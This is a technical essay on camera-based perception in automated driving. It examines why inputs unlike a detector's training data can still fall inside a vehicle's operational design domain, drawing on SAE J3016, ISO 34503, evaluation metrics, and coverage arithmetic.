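# Out-of-distribution inputs inside the operational design domain as a class of defect in learned perception

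## Learned perception and its training data

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions the manufacturer states it designed the system for, such as city streets by day and night in anything short of heavy snow. The system recognises what is on the road using a learned perception component, a model that turns sensor data into objects, classes or regions and whose behaviour comes from a finite set of examples. Those examples need not match the ODD, so a vehicle can be operating within its ODD and still receive a camera image unlike anything in training. Some safety engineers treat such inputs as signs of a class of defect, comparable to the recurring bugs that software testers look for.

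### From pixels to a manoeuvre

Driving software typically has four modules: sensing, perception, planning and control (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025, *To New Beginnings*). An image from a forward camera might have 1280 by 720 pixels with three colour values each, or about 2.8 million numbers. A detector converts these into a short list of boxes, each with a class such as "person", a position and a confidence score, and drops the boxes whose score is too low. A tracker links the remaining boxes to those from earlier images and works out each object's speed and direction. A predictor extends each track a few seconds into the future. The planner computes a path that stays clear of the predicted tracks, and the controller turns that path into steering and braking.

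If the detector misses a person on the kerb, there is no box, and therefore no track or predicted path. The planner then computes its route as if the kerb were empty. Stratil and colleagues list this propagation of detection errors through tracking and prediction among the weaknesses of modular pipelines. Missing the person in a single image usually does little harm, because a tracker can carry an existing track forward using the person's estimated motion. If the detector misses the person in every image, there is no track to carry forward, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres every second without detecting them.

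Other sensors may fill the gap. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a system that combines independent detections from cameras, radars and lidars (laser scanners that measure distance), so that one sensor can supply an object that another missed. The benefit depends on how independent the detections are. A lidar detector is often a trained model too, and its training examples may come from the same drives as the camera detector's. A learned planner does not remove the problem either. The planner in *FlowR2A* (2026) samples 60 candidate trajectories and selects one. In one documented failure, the perception encoder missed a vehicle that came into view partway through the manoeuvre, and a collision followed.

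### Training a detector

The raw material is labelled images. BDD100K, a public dataset that many researchers use, contains 100,000 driving images and ten object classes for the detection task, according to *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025). Each example pairs an image x with a label y, here the boxes and classes that count as the right answer. The detector is a function f with a very large number of adjustable parameters w. A loss function L gives a large number when the detector's boxes are far from the labelled ones and a small number when they are close. Training lowers the average loss over the n examples,

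(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

by repeating one step many times. The training program computes the gradient of this average, which is the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η · ∇(average loss),

where η is the step size. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. Whatever features the detector ends up using are those that happened to lower the loss on these examples.

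The standard loss also doesn't account for how dangerous an error is. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that the loss gives every example the same weight, although mistaking a person for road is far worse than mistaking a bus for a truck.

A low training loss is weak evidence that a detector will work on new images. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that deep networks often have more parameters than training examples, so a network could in principle fit its examples without learning much that carries over to new ones. Engineers therefore set some labelled images aside before training and score the finished detector on those. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split into training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends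 on.

### Two scores

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of objects really present that the component fails to report:

FNR = missed objects / (missed objects + found objects).

If the test images contain 200 stop signs and the detector reports 190 of them, the false negative rate (FNR) is 10/200, or 5%. Many papers instead give recall, the share of signs found, so FNR = 1 − recall. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses FNR to score a stop-sign recogniser because a missed stop sign may cause a worse accident than a false detection. The recogniser's initial FNR was 3.33%.

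Segmentation components assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Their usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For one class, intersection over union is the number of pixels that the model and the label both assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them does. For example, in an image of 100 pixels, 40 are road, and the model marks 50 as road, 30 of them correctly. The union is 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 pixels, so the score for road is 30/60 = 0.50. For "not road", the two agree on 40 pixels out of a union of 70, which gives 0.57. The mean over both classes is about 0.54. Sahu and Carlan measured an mIoU of 57.68% for a model that segments railway track. Box detectors use the same ratio to decide whether a detection is correct, commonly requiring an overlap of at least 0.5 with the labelled box.

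Both scores are averages that do not account for where errors occur. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that standard detection metrics treat all errors equally, regardless of how they affect collision avoidance. A missed pedestrian 80 metres away on the far pavement adds as much to the FNR as one stepping off the kerb directly in front of the car.

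### What a good test score supports

Suppose the test images are independent draws from the same probability distribution as the images the car will meet on the road. Then a test score supports a precise claim. Let T be the error rate on n test images and R the true error rate over the whole distribution. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the two differ by more than a margin ε:

P(|T − R| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

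With 10,000 test images and a 5% chance of being wrong, ε is about 0.014. A model that errs on 3% of the test images therefore errs on between 1.6% and 4.4% of all images from that distribution. The inequality is appealing for neural networks largely because it requires no understanding of how the model works inside. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) bases its statistical test on concentration bounds of this sort.

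The claim holds only if the examples are independent. Ten thousand video frames from one afternoon's drive provide far less information than ten thousand independent draws. Abrecht and colleagues warn against putting nearly identical frames from one sequence in both the training and the test set. They mention Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset that keeps each city entirely within one split. Reusing a test set also makes it less reliable. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives an example in which one generates k predictors that guess at random, keeps those that happen to beat 50% on the test set, and takes a majority vote among them. The vote beats chance on that test set by a margin of order √(k/n), where n is the number of test examples. For 100 predictors and 10,000 examples, the margin is around ten percentage points, but the vote does no better than chance on fresh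 data.

Careful engineers can deal with both problems, but the same-distribution assumption is harder because it concerns the road. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call it the "closed-world assumption", meaning that training, test and operational data all come from one distribution. When it fails, the test score is still correct for the distribution that produced the test images, but it supports no claim about the new distribution unless engineers know how the two are related. The *Environment and Distribution Shift* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with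 the same simple texture and the detector had learned to recognize that texture.

A model can also fail on one kind of input without much changing its average error rate. Suppose that 1% of the images on the road are of a kind absent from both training and test data, and that the model errs on 3% of the rest. That 1% might include every wheelchair user the car meets. The overall error rate is 2.97% if the model gets all the unfamiliar images right and 3.97% if it gets them all wrong, and few people would notice the difference in a fleet average.

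### Inputs outside the training distribution

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which a model's training examples come, or from which its developers assume they come. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that is absent from this distribution or very improbable under it. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, remark that the field has no generally agreed definition. This is because developers have only a sample of the distribution, and because "improbable" depends on what one measures. Every new photograph is improbable when measured by exact pixel values, but hardly any are when measured by weather and type of object.

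An OOD input need not produce an error, since a network may well classify an unfamiliar image correctly. Errors can also occur without OOD inputs. Sinha and colleagues note that a model can do badly on rare inputs even when the training and test distributions are identical, because the finite training sample held too few of them.

Covariate shift is one of the two kinds of change that matter most on the road. The distribution of inputs p(x) changes, while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. The standard example is a detector trained on daytime images and used at night. The night images look different, but the correct label for a person in them is still "person".

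In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them, without adaptation, on images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset. At night, mAP50, a standard score that combines precision and recall across classes, fell by 50% to 63%. For YOLO11m, one of the better detectors, the false negative rate (FNR) for persons, the share of labelled persons it missed, rose from about 45% on clear days to about 64% at night. The daytime rate is high partly because it counts every labelled person, however small or distant. Precision, the share of reported persons who were actually there, barely changed, from 75% by day to 74% at night. The detections that reached the rest of the software were therefore about as reliable as before, but there were far fewer of them, and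 nothing in the list of boxes marks the ones that are missing.

The night images also came from different cameras and places, but darkness probably mattered most, since YOLO11m lost almost nothing on cars in fog images from the same second dataset. The average over classes hid a loss in fog, where YOLO11m's mAP50 did not fall but its score for persons fell by a tenth. Methods built for this kind of gap recover some of the loss. The method in *Simulating Distribution Dynamics* (2025) learns from clear daytime images and reaches an average precision of 20.56% for persons on rainy nights, against 16.67% for a rival method.

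Statisticians correct for covariate shift by weighting each training example by the ratio of its probability on the road to its probability in training. If rain makes up 10% of the training images and 30% of the driving, each rainy image counts three times. But if none of the training images show snow, the ratio's denominator is zero and there are no snowy images to weight, so reweighting cannot make up for the missing examples.

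The other change is the appearance of a new class. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which many detection datasets lack because nobody foresaw them. A detector with a fixed list of classes that doesn't include "scooter rider" has to assign the rider to another class or report nothing. They expect it would generally label the rider "pedestrian". That mistake is fairly lucky, since the planner will at least keep clear of the box, but a predictor built around walking people may badly underestimate how far the rider will travel in two seconds. Unlike with nightfall, the detector would still be wrong even if it matched the old labels perfectly.

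Abrecht and colleagues also describe a road sign that obliges drivers to stop and that resembles no sign in the training data. If that sign stands on a street inside the ODD, the car may drive through it even though the camera works, the code runs as its programmers wrote it, and the test was scored honestly. Sahu and Carlan classify an input that the manufacturer undertook to handle and the model never learned as a defect, in a class specific to the data behind trained components. Whether "defect" is the right word depends first on what the manufacturer undertook to handle.

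## How SAE J3016 defines the operational design domain

The usual definition of the operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued this vocabulary in January 2014 and last revised it in April 2021. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) worked on that revision too and publishes a technically equivalent text under its own number. ISO lists its version as "to be revised", but no new edition has appeared, so the 2021 wording is still current.

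J3016 sorts driving features into six levels by how they divide driving between the human and the system. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2 the system does part of it and a human driver supervises. At Level 3 the automated driving system (ADS) drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the ADS must also be able to reach a safe stop without help. Level 5 has the same requirements as Level 4 but is not limited to an operational design domain (ODD).

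SAE J3016 imposes no requirements. A feature that sometimes relies on a remote human to take over is Level 3, not Level 4, but SAE International warns against concluding that it is therefore "non-compliant" or "unsafe". Requirements come from other texts, such as the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported in June 2026 that this regulation had been approved.

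### "Specifically designed to function"

Clause 3.21 defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a system or feature is "specifically designed to function". This definition concerns what the designers intended, not how well the product performs. The manufacturer sets the ODD. SAE International adds that no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's driving automation level, because the level expresses a design intention.

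In one of SAE's examples, a feature that its manufacturer designed for Level 5 does not automatically drop to Level 4 when it encounters a road it cannot drive. The two levels differ only in whether an ODD limits the feature, so failing somewhere does not put that place outside the ODD.

The concept of an ODD is useful only if it depends on what the designers intended. If an ODD were instead the set of conditions in which the car does in fact drive safely, every crash the car caused would show that it had been outside its ODD, and no manufacturer could ever break a promise that its car would drive safely within its ODD. The introduction to ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), a standard for writing ODDs down, comes close to this second definition when it describes the ODD as conditions in which an ADS "can perform" the driving task safely, but the clauses that follow return to what the designers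 intended.

SAE's definition then lists environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions after the words "including, but not limited to", so a manufacturer may add other conditions, such as a maximum speed. The ODD may also depend on the "presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". One of SAE International's examples is a feature designed for slow traffic on access-controlled freeways in fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. Another is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph.

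If a manufacturer writes nothing about horses, J3016 has no rule for deciding whether a road with a horse on it is inside the ODD, because its list of conditions is open.

### Briefly obscured lane lines

Some conditions change within seconds. Example 5 to the definition concerns a Level 3 highway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When something obscures the lines for a short stretch, the car continues using other sensors, a digital map or the vehicle ahead until they reappear. A little later the lines disappear for longer, and the ADS prompts the person on board to take over.

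Read literally, the definition would have the car leave its ODD twice, because a required condition was missing twice. SAE International takes a different view. Under Note 1, a transient change is not necessarily an ODD exit, since "the ADS determines when such a change in conditions requires fallback performance". (Fallback is the handover or safe stop that follows when the ADS cannot go on driving normally.)

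This is sensible, since a car that stopped for every worn metre of paint would be a hazard. But the boundary then depends partly on decisions made by the system it is supposed to limit. J3016 does not specify how long an interruption can last before it counts as an exit. A manufacturer can set a limit, and ISO gives the example of an ODD that allows up to two minutes of heavy rain.

The more plausible reading of Note 1 is that the ADS has some discretion over short interruptions, but that lasting fog beyond the limit is outside the ODD whether or not the ADS has noticed it. Level 3 and 4 features are supposed to monitor and enforce their own ODD limits, so on a stricter reading one could argue that no exit occurs until the ADS determines that it has. That can't be right, because an ADS that failed to notice the fog would then still be inside its ODD.

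### One domain with many variables

A car may have several features, for instance a motorway pilot and a parking function, and each comes with its own ODD. But a single feature has only one ODD, however many variables go into it. If C₁ to Cₙ are the conditions that the manufacturer sets, the car is inside the ODD when

C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ

all hold at the same time. In SAE International's words, a feature will operate as designed "only when all the ODD-defining variables satisfy design criteria". For the slow-traffic freeway feature, heavy rain is enough to take the car outside, even if the road, the traffic and the lane markings are all as they should be. If engineers spoke of a "road ODD" and a "weather ODD" instead, they could describe that car as within its road ODD, which would be true and no help to anybody.

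The 2014 edition used the phrase "driving mode" where later editions use "operational design domain" (ODD). SAE International now advises against the older phrase because it is imprecise and leaves out many of the conditions that make up an ODD; "motorway mode", for example, does not specify whether fog is included.

The limits of an ODD generally reflect what the technology can do. Airport shuttles have run without drivers for decades because barriers keep everything else off their track, which makes Level 4 much easier to reach there than on an open street. According to a footnote in section 6, the limits may also reflect business considerations, such as revenue or the manufacturer's approach to risk. A robotaxi company might leave out a suburb because too few people there would pay for rides, even though its cars could drive there. The limits of an ODD are therefore a poor guide to what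 a detector can recognise. Some conditions outside the ODD may be easy for the detector, and the definition doesn't guarantee that every condition inside it will be easy.

Level 5 automation has no ODD limits, but SAE International explains "unconditional" as covering the roads and conditions in the vehicle's region of the world that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. A white-out snowstorm or a flooded road may still stop the car. A pedestrian who looks unlike any in the training data would not excuse a failure, since ordinary drivers cope with such people all the time.

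Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, note that even experts may disagree about the line between Levels 4 and 5, because "unconditional" does not mean "everywhere on earth". Their larger criticism is that a single scale from 0 to 5 mixes what the system can do, and under which conditions, with what the human has to do. They want separate descriptors for each.

The evidence for this complaint is mainly a workshop with seven experts, which is thin, but SAE International itself acknowledges that it merged the two axes for simplicity, and that J3016 therefore contains less detail about ODD attributes than about the roles of human and system. Its remedy is the "usage specification", which combines a level with an ODD, so calling a car "Level 4" without giving its ODD is an incomplete description.

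### The undetected pedestrian

Clause 3.12 gives two triggers for fallback, an ODD exit and a "performance-relevant system failure". Clause 3.17 defines the second as a malfunction, in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that stops the driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis.

Suppose a Level 4 car is driving through a city centre on a dry afternoon, and its ODD includes that street, that weather and pedestrians. A person in a bulky carnival costume steps off the kerb. The cameras and computers work and the code runs as written, but the detector's training data contained nothing like the costume, and it outputs no bounding box for the person. J3016 contains no example of this kind, so the answers below are interpretations of its wording, not SAE's positions.

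It is hard to call this an ODD exit, because every condition the manufacturer listed still holds. The manufacturer might reply that nobody "specifically designed" the car for carnival costumes, and could cite SAE's example of a traffic-jam feature that asks the human to take over because it cannot handle a crash scene. But the ODD consists of operating conditions that the manufacturer sets in advance. If any unforeseen object could move the boundary after the event, the ADS could not enforce the boundary while driving, which SAE expects Level 3 and 4 features to do.

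It is less clear whether this is a system failure. One argument against is that the definition requires a "malfunction", and SAE International's examples are a failed camera, a failed radar sensor, a burst tyre and a failed computing module, all of which take away an ability the car used to have. The car never had the ability to detect the costumed pedestrian, so nothing in it has stopped working. The phrase "on a sustained basis" also supports this argument, because the detector may well find the next hundred pedestrians without trouble.

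The case for treating a missed pedestrian as a system failure rests on Note 1 to clause 3.17, which extends the definition to failures that keep a system from performing at "full capability according to design intention". The designers intended the car to detect pedestrians in this city, and it did not detect one. Note 2 gives this reading some support. It exempts transient lapses caused by inherent design limitations, but only for Level 1 and 2 features, where a human driver is supervising. The exemption would be unnecessary if such lapses could never be system failures, and its restriction to Levels 1 and 2 suggests that the same lapse at Level 4 might count as one.

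The narrower reading seems better on balance, because the definition requires a malfunction and notes explain a definition rather than replace it. An uncomfortable consequence is that the car is operating normally until it hits the pedestrian, since clause 3.26 defines "routine/normal" operation as driving within the ODD while no performance-relevant system failure is occurring.

The wider reading would change the label but probably not the vehicle's behavior. At Levels 3 to 5 the ADS monitors its own performance, so in practice someone or something has to detect the failure before fallback can begin. An ADS that has produced no bounding box for the pedestrian has no obvious way to detect that failure.

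J3016 provides for some situations inside the ODD that a car cannot manage. In one example from SAE International, a Level 4 car encounters unannounced roadworks "within its ODD" and requests a new path from a remote human. In another, it stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, which the remote human identifies as an empty bag. In both cases the car detects that it needs help.

| Event | Inside the ODD? | Malfunction? | Response under J3016 |
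| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A radar sensor fails on a Level 3 car | Yes | Yes | Fallback: the ADS asks the user to take over |
| Traffic clears for a Level 3 traffic-jam feature | No | No | Fallback: the ADS asks the user to take over |
| A Level 4 car meets unannounced roadworks | Yes | No | A remote human suggests a path |
| A Level 4 car fails to detect a costumed pedestrian | Yes | Depends on the reading | None on the narrower reading; fallback on the wider one, if the ADS notices |

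J3016 has no term for the last row. The term in ISO 21448, a separate safety standard, is "functional insufficiency", which covers shortcomings that can lead to a hazard without any malfunction.

### From a definition to a list of attributes

J3016 tells a manufacturer what an ODD is but not how to write one. ISO 34503, the standard for writing ODDs down, fills that gap with a tree of attributes. At the top, ISO divides an ODD into three groups:

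- Scenery elements are things that stay in place: zones, the drivable area, junctions, permanent structures and temporary ones.
- Environmental conditions are weather, particulates, illumination and connectivity.
- Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself.

Each group branches further, so that weather, for example, splits into air temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall. Whoever writes the ODD must provide an objective measurement for each attribute, and may add new attributes that do not conflict with the existing ones. In the small example ODD below, the rain threshold and the speed rule come from ISO, and the rest is invented.

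| Group | Included | Excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenery elements | Primary, distributor and local roads inside a geofenced city; clear lane markings; signalled intersections | Motorways; roundabouts; mobile work zones |
| Environmental conditions | Day, and night with street lighting; dry weather or rain below 2.5 mm/h | Any snowfall; heavier rain |
| Dynamic elements | Motor vehicles and vulnerable road users; own speed up to 70 km/h when dry and 40 km/h in rain | Higher speeds |

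The speed rule shows why the ODD should be treated as a joint set. The ODD includes driving at 60 km/h and driving in rain of 1 mm/h, but not driving at 60 km/h in that rain. Separate lists of permitted speeds and permitted rainfall could not express this restriction.

ISO also names two domains that an ODD should be compared with. The target operational domain is the set of real conditions where the ADS will work. The current operational domain is the set of conditions around the car at this moment. While driving, the ADS compares the current domain with its ODD, and if the car is about to leave the ODD, the ADS slows down, hands over control or heads for a safe stop. With the sample ODD, this comparison is simple for rain. When the rate climbs from 1 to 4 mm/h, the car is about to leave the ODD or has already left it.

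The costumed pedestrian, by contrast, is inside the sample ODD. ISO's term "vulnerable road user" covers motorcyclists, cyclists, pedestrians, horse riders and people with disabilities or reduced mobility. Under ISO's rules, a manufacturer that names a broad attribute also includes all its predefined sub-attributes, even those it does not mention. Costumes are not a predefined sub-attribute, but a pedestrian in a costume is still a pedestrian. The same rule brings every wheelchair user in the city into the sample ODD.

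### Conditions and sensor inputs

A longer list would help a manufacturer close the gap only for cases that somebody has thought of. An engineer who has seen the carnival can add "pedestrians in costume" and either exclude them or collect images of them. But the list describes the world in words, while the detector receives numbers. The 1280 by 720 camera image from the previous section contains about 2.8 million numbers, and if each can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than six million digits. Nearly all of those images are noise, but the ones that show a plausible city street are still far too many to list.

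The phrase "pedestrian, daylight, dry" on the list covers an enormous number of these images because it does not specify the person's clothing, posture, size, distance or direction, what they are carrying, what hides part of them, or what is behind them. Even if only ten such features mattered and each had ten possible values, the phrase would cover ten billion combinations. Adding an attribute to the ODD divides the set of images more finely but falls far short of listing them.

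The list also has to be readable, because ISO wants users and dispatchers to understand an ODD well enough to respect its limits. This rules out defining an ODD by pixel values. But a detector may fail because of a mixture of texture and light that has no name. The roadside detector that learned a game engine's simple texture failed on real roads, and no ordinary description of a road would have included the property it relied on.

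Checking the list while driving poses a further difficulty. A rain sensor can measure rainfall without the pedestrian detector, but the car cannot check whether the people nearby are of the kinds the ODD includes until the pedestrian detector, the component in doubt, has detected them.

ISO acknowledges that no practical ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence in the place of deployment. In *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020) call SAE's definition "rather broad" and explain this gap by describing an ODD as an attempt to turn an open world, where almost anything can happen, into a closed one by stating assumptions. A smaller ODD lowers the risk, as the airport shuttle behind its barriers shows, but can't remove it on a public street, because the assumptions may be wrong and the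 engineers who made them may be unable to tell which ones.

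## Where the training data and the operational design domain part

An operational design domain (ODD) that includes pedestrians also includes a pedestrian in a costume, but the camera image of that pedestrian may be unlike any in the training data. The ODD describes streets, while the training distribution describes sensor data, so comparing them requires accounting for how the camera turns a street into an image.

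### From scene to image

Let w be a scene, meaning everything physically around the car at one moment, and let C be the set of scenes that meet every condition of the ODD. The camera converts w into an image x:

x = S(w).

S stands for the lens, the image sensor and the processing of the raw signal, all working to specification. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, use a sensor function like this one. An in-ODD out-of-distribution (OOD) input is an image x = S(w) for which

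w ∈ C and p(x) < ε,

where p is the training distribution and ε is a small number that somebody has to choose. In words, the manufacturer undertook to handle the scene, but the image is absent from the training distribution or very improbable under it.

It is not always possible to tell from an image whether its scene is inside the ODD. If the edge of a geofenced city runs between two similar terraced streets, images of the two may be nearly identical although only one street is inside. A replacement camera with different colour processing can also make images of an ordinary street improbable, though the street has not changed. Abrecht and colleagues therefore distinguish an ODD distribution, over things like weather and road users, from a sensor data distribution, over pixels or laser points. A camera and a lidar on the same car share the ODD distribution but have different sensor data distributions.

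The definition also has to specify which distribution p is. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer in many applications because it is generally unclear which distribution to check a sample against. For an aircraft that recognises runways, one could use the training photographs or "all feasible runway pictures when approaching a runway". For driving, the second choice would be every image that the ODD can produce, so no input from inside the ODD could be out of distribution. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) states the usual convention, that the model's training set defines what is out of distribution.

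*Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) uses "out-of-domain" and "out-of-distribution" interchangeably, and "domain" there refers to the training data, not the operational design domain (ODD). A pedestrian in a costume can therefore be "out of domain" in that paper's sense but well inside the ODD.

How much these inputs matter depends on how often they occur on the road. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper on aircraft systems, defines a model's probability of failure as

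Pr(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x).

The sum runs over all possible inputs, 1_f(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and Pr(x) is the probability of x in operation. A test score uses test-set frequencies in place of Pr(x), so out-of-distribution inputs inside the operational design domain barely affect it if the test images come from the same drives as the training images.

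### Four combinations

The sample ODD from the previous section covers a geofenced city by day and by lit night, in dry weather or light rain. It excludes snowfall and roundabouts, among other things. Suppose the developers recorded their training images in that city, including at its roundabouts, and it never snowed while they recorded.

| | Familiar from training | Absent or very improbable in training |
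| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the ODD | An adult in everyday clothes at a signalled crossing | A pedestrian in a carnival costume |
| Outside the ODD | Cars circulating on a roundabout | A street in heavy snowfall |

The manufacturer may have excluded roundabouts from the operational design domain because the planner could not reliably estimate gaps in the circulating traffic. The detector probably still recognises cars on a roundabout very well, so a check for unfamiliar images would not detect that the car had left the domain.

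Developers may also deliberately train on conditions that the operational design domain excludes. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) notes that a model's domain may be larger than the system's "to provide robustness". For example, if a car's domain excludes snow, a snow shower can still begin before the car reaches a safe place to stop, and the detector should keep finding people until then.

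Heavy snowfall puts the car outside its ODD and also produces images unfamiliar to the detector. A thermometer and a precipitation sensor may be enough to establish that the car should stop, without any check on whether the detector's training data included such images.

Engineers can sometimes handle a known gap by giving the model a smaller domain than the component around it. In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, a component for aircraft takeoff has to work at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few recorded takeoffs below sea level to train on, so the engineers restrict the learned model to sea level and above, and other parts of the component handle the lower altitudes. This works because an altimeter can show whether the aircraft is below sea level. It would not work for pedestrians in unfamiliar costumes, because no instrument measures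 whether a costume is unfamiliar.

The same paper uses the category "novelty" for data that fall within an ODD's listed parameters but should be outside it, and would be if the engineers had listed at least one more parameter. Under this scheme, one could treat the costumed pedestrian as an error in the ODD description and correct it by adding a parameter for clothing. That may be right for a flight envelope, where operators control where the aircraft flies. On a public street, it mostly corrects the document, because the car would still depend on the same detector to recognise the costume.

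### The regions in Hodge and colleagues' diagram

Hodge and colleagues draw these relations as nested regions. The outermost region, W, contains all the data the system could encounter. Within it lies C, the ODD. M is the region the learned model covers, which they describe as an approximation of the ODD. They attribute the part of C outside M to missing or wrong training data, and several gaps inside M, labelled B, to insufficient or wrong learning.

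Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market:

- A Chinese traffic sign is in the pink region, because it is outside the ODD.
- A rare sign that appears in only a few training images may go unlearned, and belongs to the grey part of C.
- A sign that the model failed to learn because engineers tuned its training for the highest overall score belongs to a gap B.

Tuning can produce a gap of this sort. Suppose a set of 10,000 labelled signs includes 200 of one type. A model that misreads all 200 loses two percentage points of accuracy. Engineers who select training settings by overall accuracy will still prefer it to a model that reads all 200 correctly but makes 250 more mistakes elsewhere.

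The diagram simplifies by using three categories, none of which fits training images of excluded conditions, such as the roundabouts, which are familiar to the model but outside C. For Level 5 cars, Hodge and colleagues set C equal to W. SAE International's definition of Level 5 is narrower, covering only conditions that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage. The grey region also combines two different cases. The rare European sign is sparse in the training data but not absent, so it counts as OOD only if ε is large enough.

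The more serious difficulty is how Hodge and colleagues describe B. They call M "in distribution" for the model and place B inside M, but they also call B out of distribution with respect to M. Both descriptions can be true only if "out of distribution" has two meanings.

Under a data-relative definition, an input is OOD if it is absent from the training distribution or improbable under it. The sign with 200 labelled examples is then in distribution, and the model's mistake on it is an ordinary error. Under a model-relative definition, whether an input is OOD depends on whether the model can handle it. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) mentions one such definition, under which the aim is to detect samples "to which the model cannot or does not want to generalize". The certification framework that called the term a misnomer proposes another, based on whether the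 model's predictions and uncertainty estimates are reliable.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give the model-relative idea its own name. They call the set of inputs on which a model f is correct its scope:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the right answer. Anything else is "out of model scope". The badly learned sign is in distribution but out of scope. A costumed pedestrian whom the detector happens to find is out of distribution but in scope. A second network trained on the same images would have a different scope, although the training distribution is the same for both.

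Guérin and colleagues argue that safety depends on whether an input is within the model's scope, meaning the inputs it gets right, because a wrong answer is just as dangerous when the image looks familiar. They add that a model's scope is well defined, unlike the edge of a training distribution. Scope seems the right standard for judging a device that is supposed to reject wrong answers.

The data-relative definition is more useful for sorting defects by cause. If "OOD" meant "the model gets it wrong", the claim that OOD inputs lead to errors would be true by definition, and no experiment could test it. The remedies also differ. More images of the rare sign may fix the errors in the grey region, while the well-represented sign needs a different training procedure or a different way of choosing between models. From here on, "in-ODD OOD input" has its data-relative meaning, and a region B error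 is an ordinary in-distribution error, even though Hodge and colleagues label it OOD.

### Why more data leaves a gap

Abrecht and colleagues state that there will always be a gap between the sampled data and the ODD. Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose that one kind of scene inside the ODD has a chance of one in a million, and that the developers train on a million scenes. If those scenes are independent draws from the distribution that the cars will later meet, the chance that this kind of scene is missing from all of them is

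(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

A fleet that then meets 100 million scenes will meet this kind about 100 times.

Developers can reduce this risk for a single kind of scene by collecting more data. Three million training scenes would reduce the chance of missing it to about 5%. But an ODD contains many rare kinds of scene. The table gives the expected numbers for a hypothetical ODD with 1,000 kinds that each have a chance of one in a million, and 10,000 kinds that each have a chance of one in ten million.

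| Training scenes | Missing one-in-a-million kinds | Missing one-in-ten-million kinds | Encounters with missing kinds in 100 million scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 368 | 9,048 | about 127,000 |
| 10 million | practically none | 3,679 | about 37,000 |

Collecting ten times as much data removes about 71% of the encounters, well short of the 90% that a tenfold reduction would remove. The gain is smaller if there are even rarer kinds. Abrecht and colleagues warn about heavy-tailed distributions, in which rare events together remain too probable to neglect. They add that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a frequent one.

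The figure of 0.37 assumes that the images are independent, which driving data are not. Suppose the million training images consist of 10,000 short sequences, each with 100 nearly identical images of one scene. There are then only 10,000 independent chances to record the rare kind, and the probability of missing it rises from 0.37 to 0.99. The figure of 100 fleet encounters does not require independence, because the expected number is the same whether the encounters are spread out or bunched together. It does require the chance of one in a million to hold for the fleet. If the developers recorded in October and carnival is in February, more October driving will not add any images of carnival.

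Training data can lack combinations of common features as well as rare kinds of object. If each scene is described by ten attributes, such as the weather, the light, and the clothing and posture of the nearest person, and each attribute has five possible values, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Testers often settle for pairwise coverage, which requires every value of each attribute to occur at least once with every value of each other attribute. There are 45 pairs of attributes with 25 pairs of values each, which makes 1,125 pairs of values, and fewer than 200 well-chosen scenes can cover them all. The developers could then truthfully report complete pairwise coverage with more than 99.99% of the combinations unseen. Even a million scenes, each with a different combination, would cover only about a tenth of the total.

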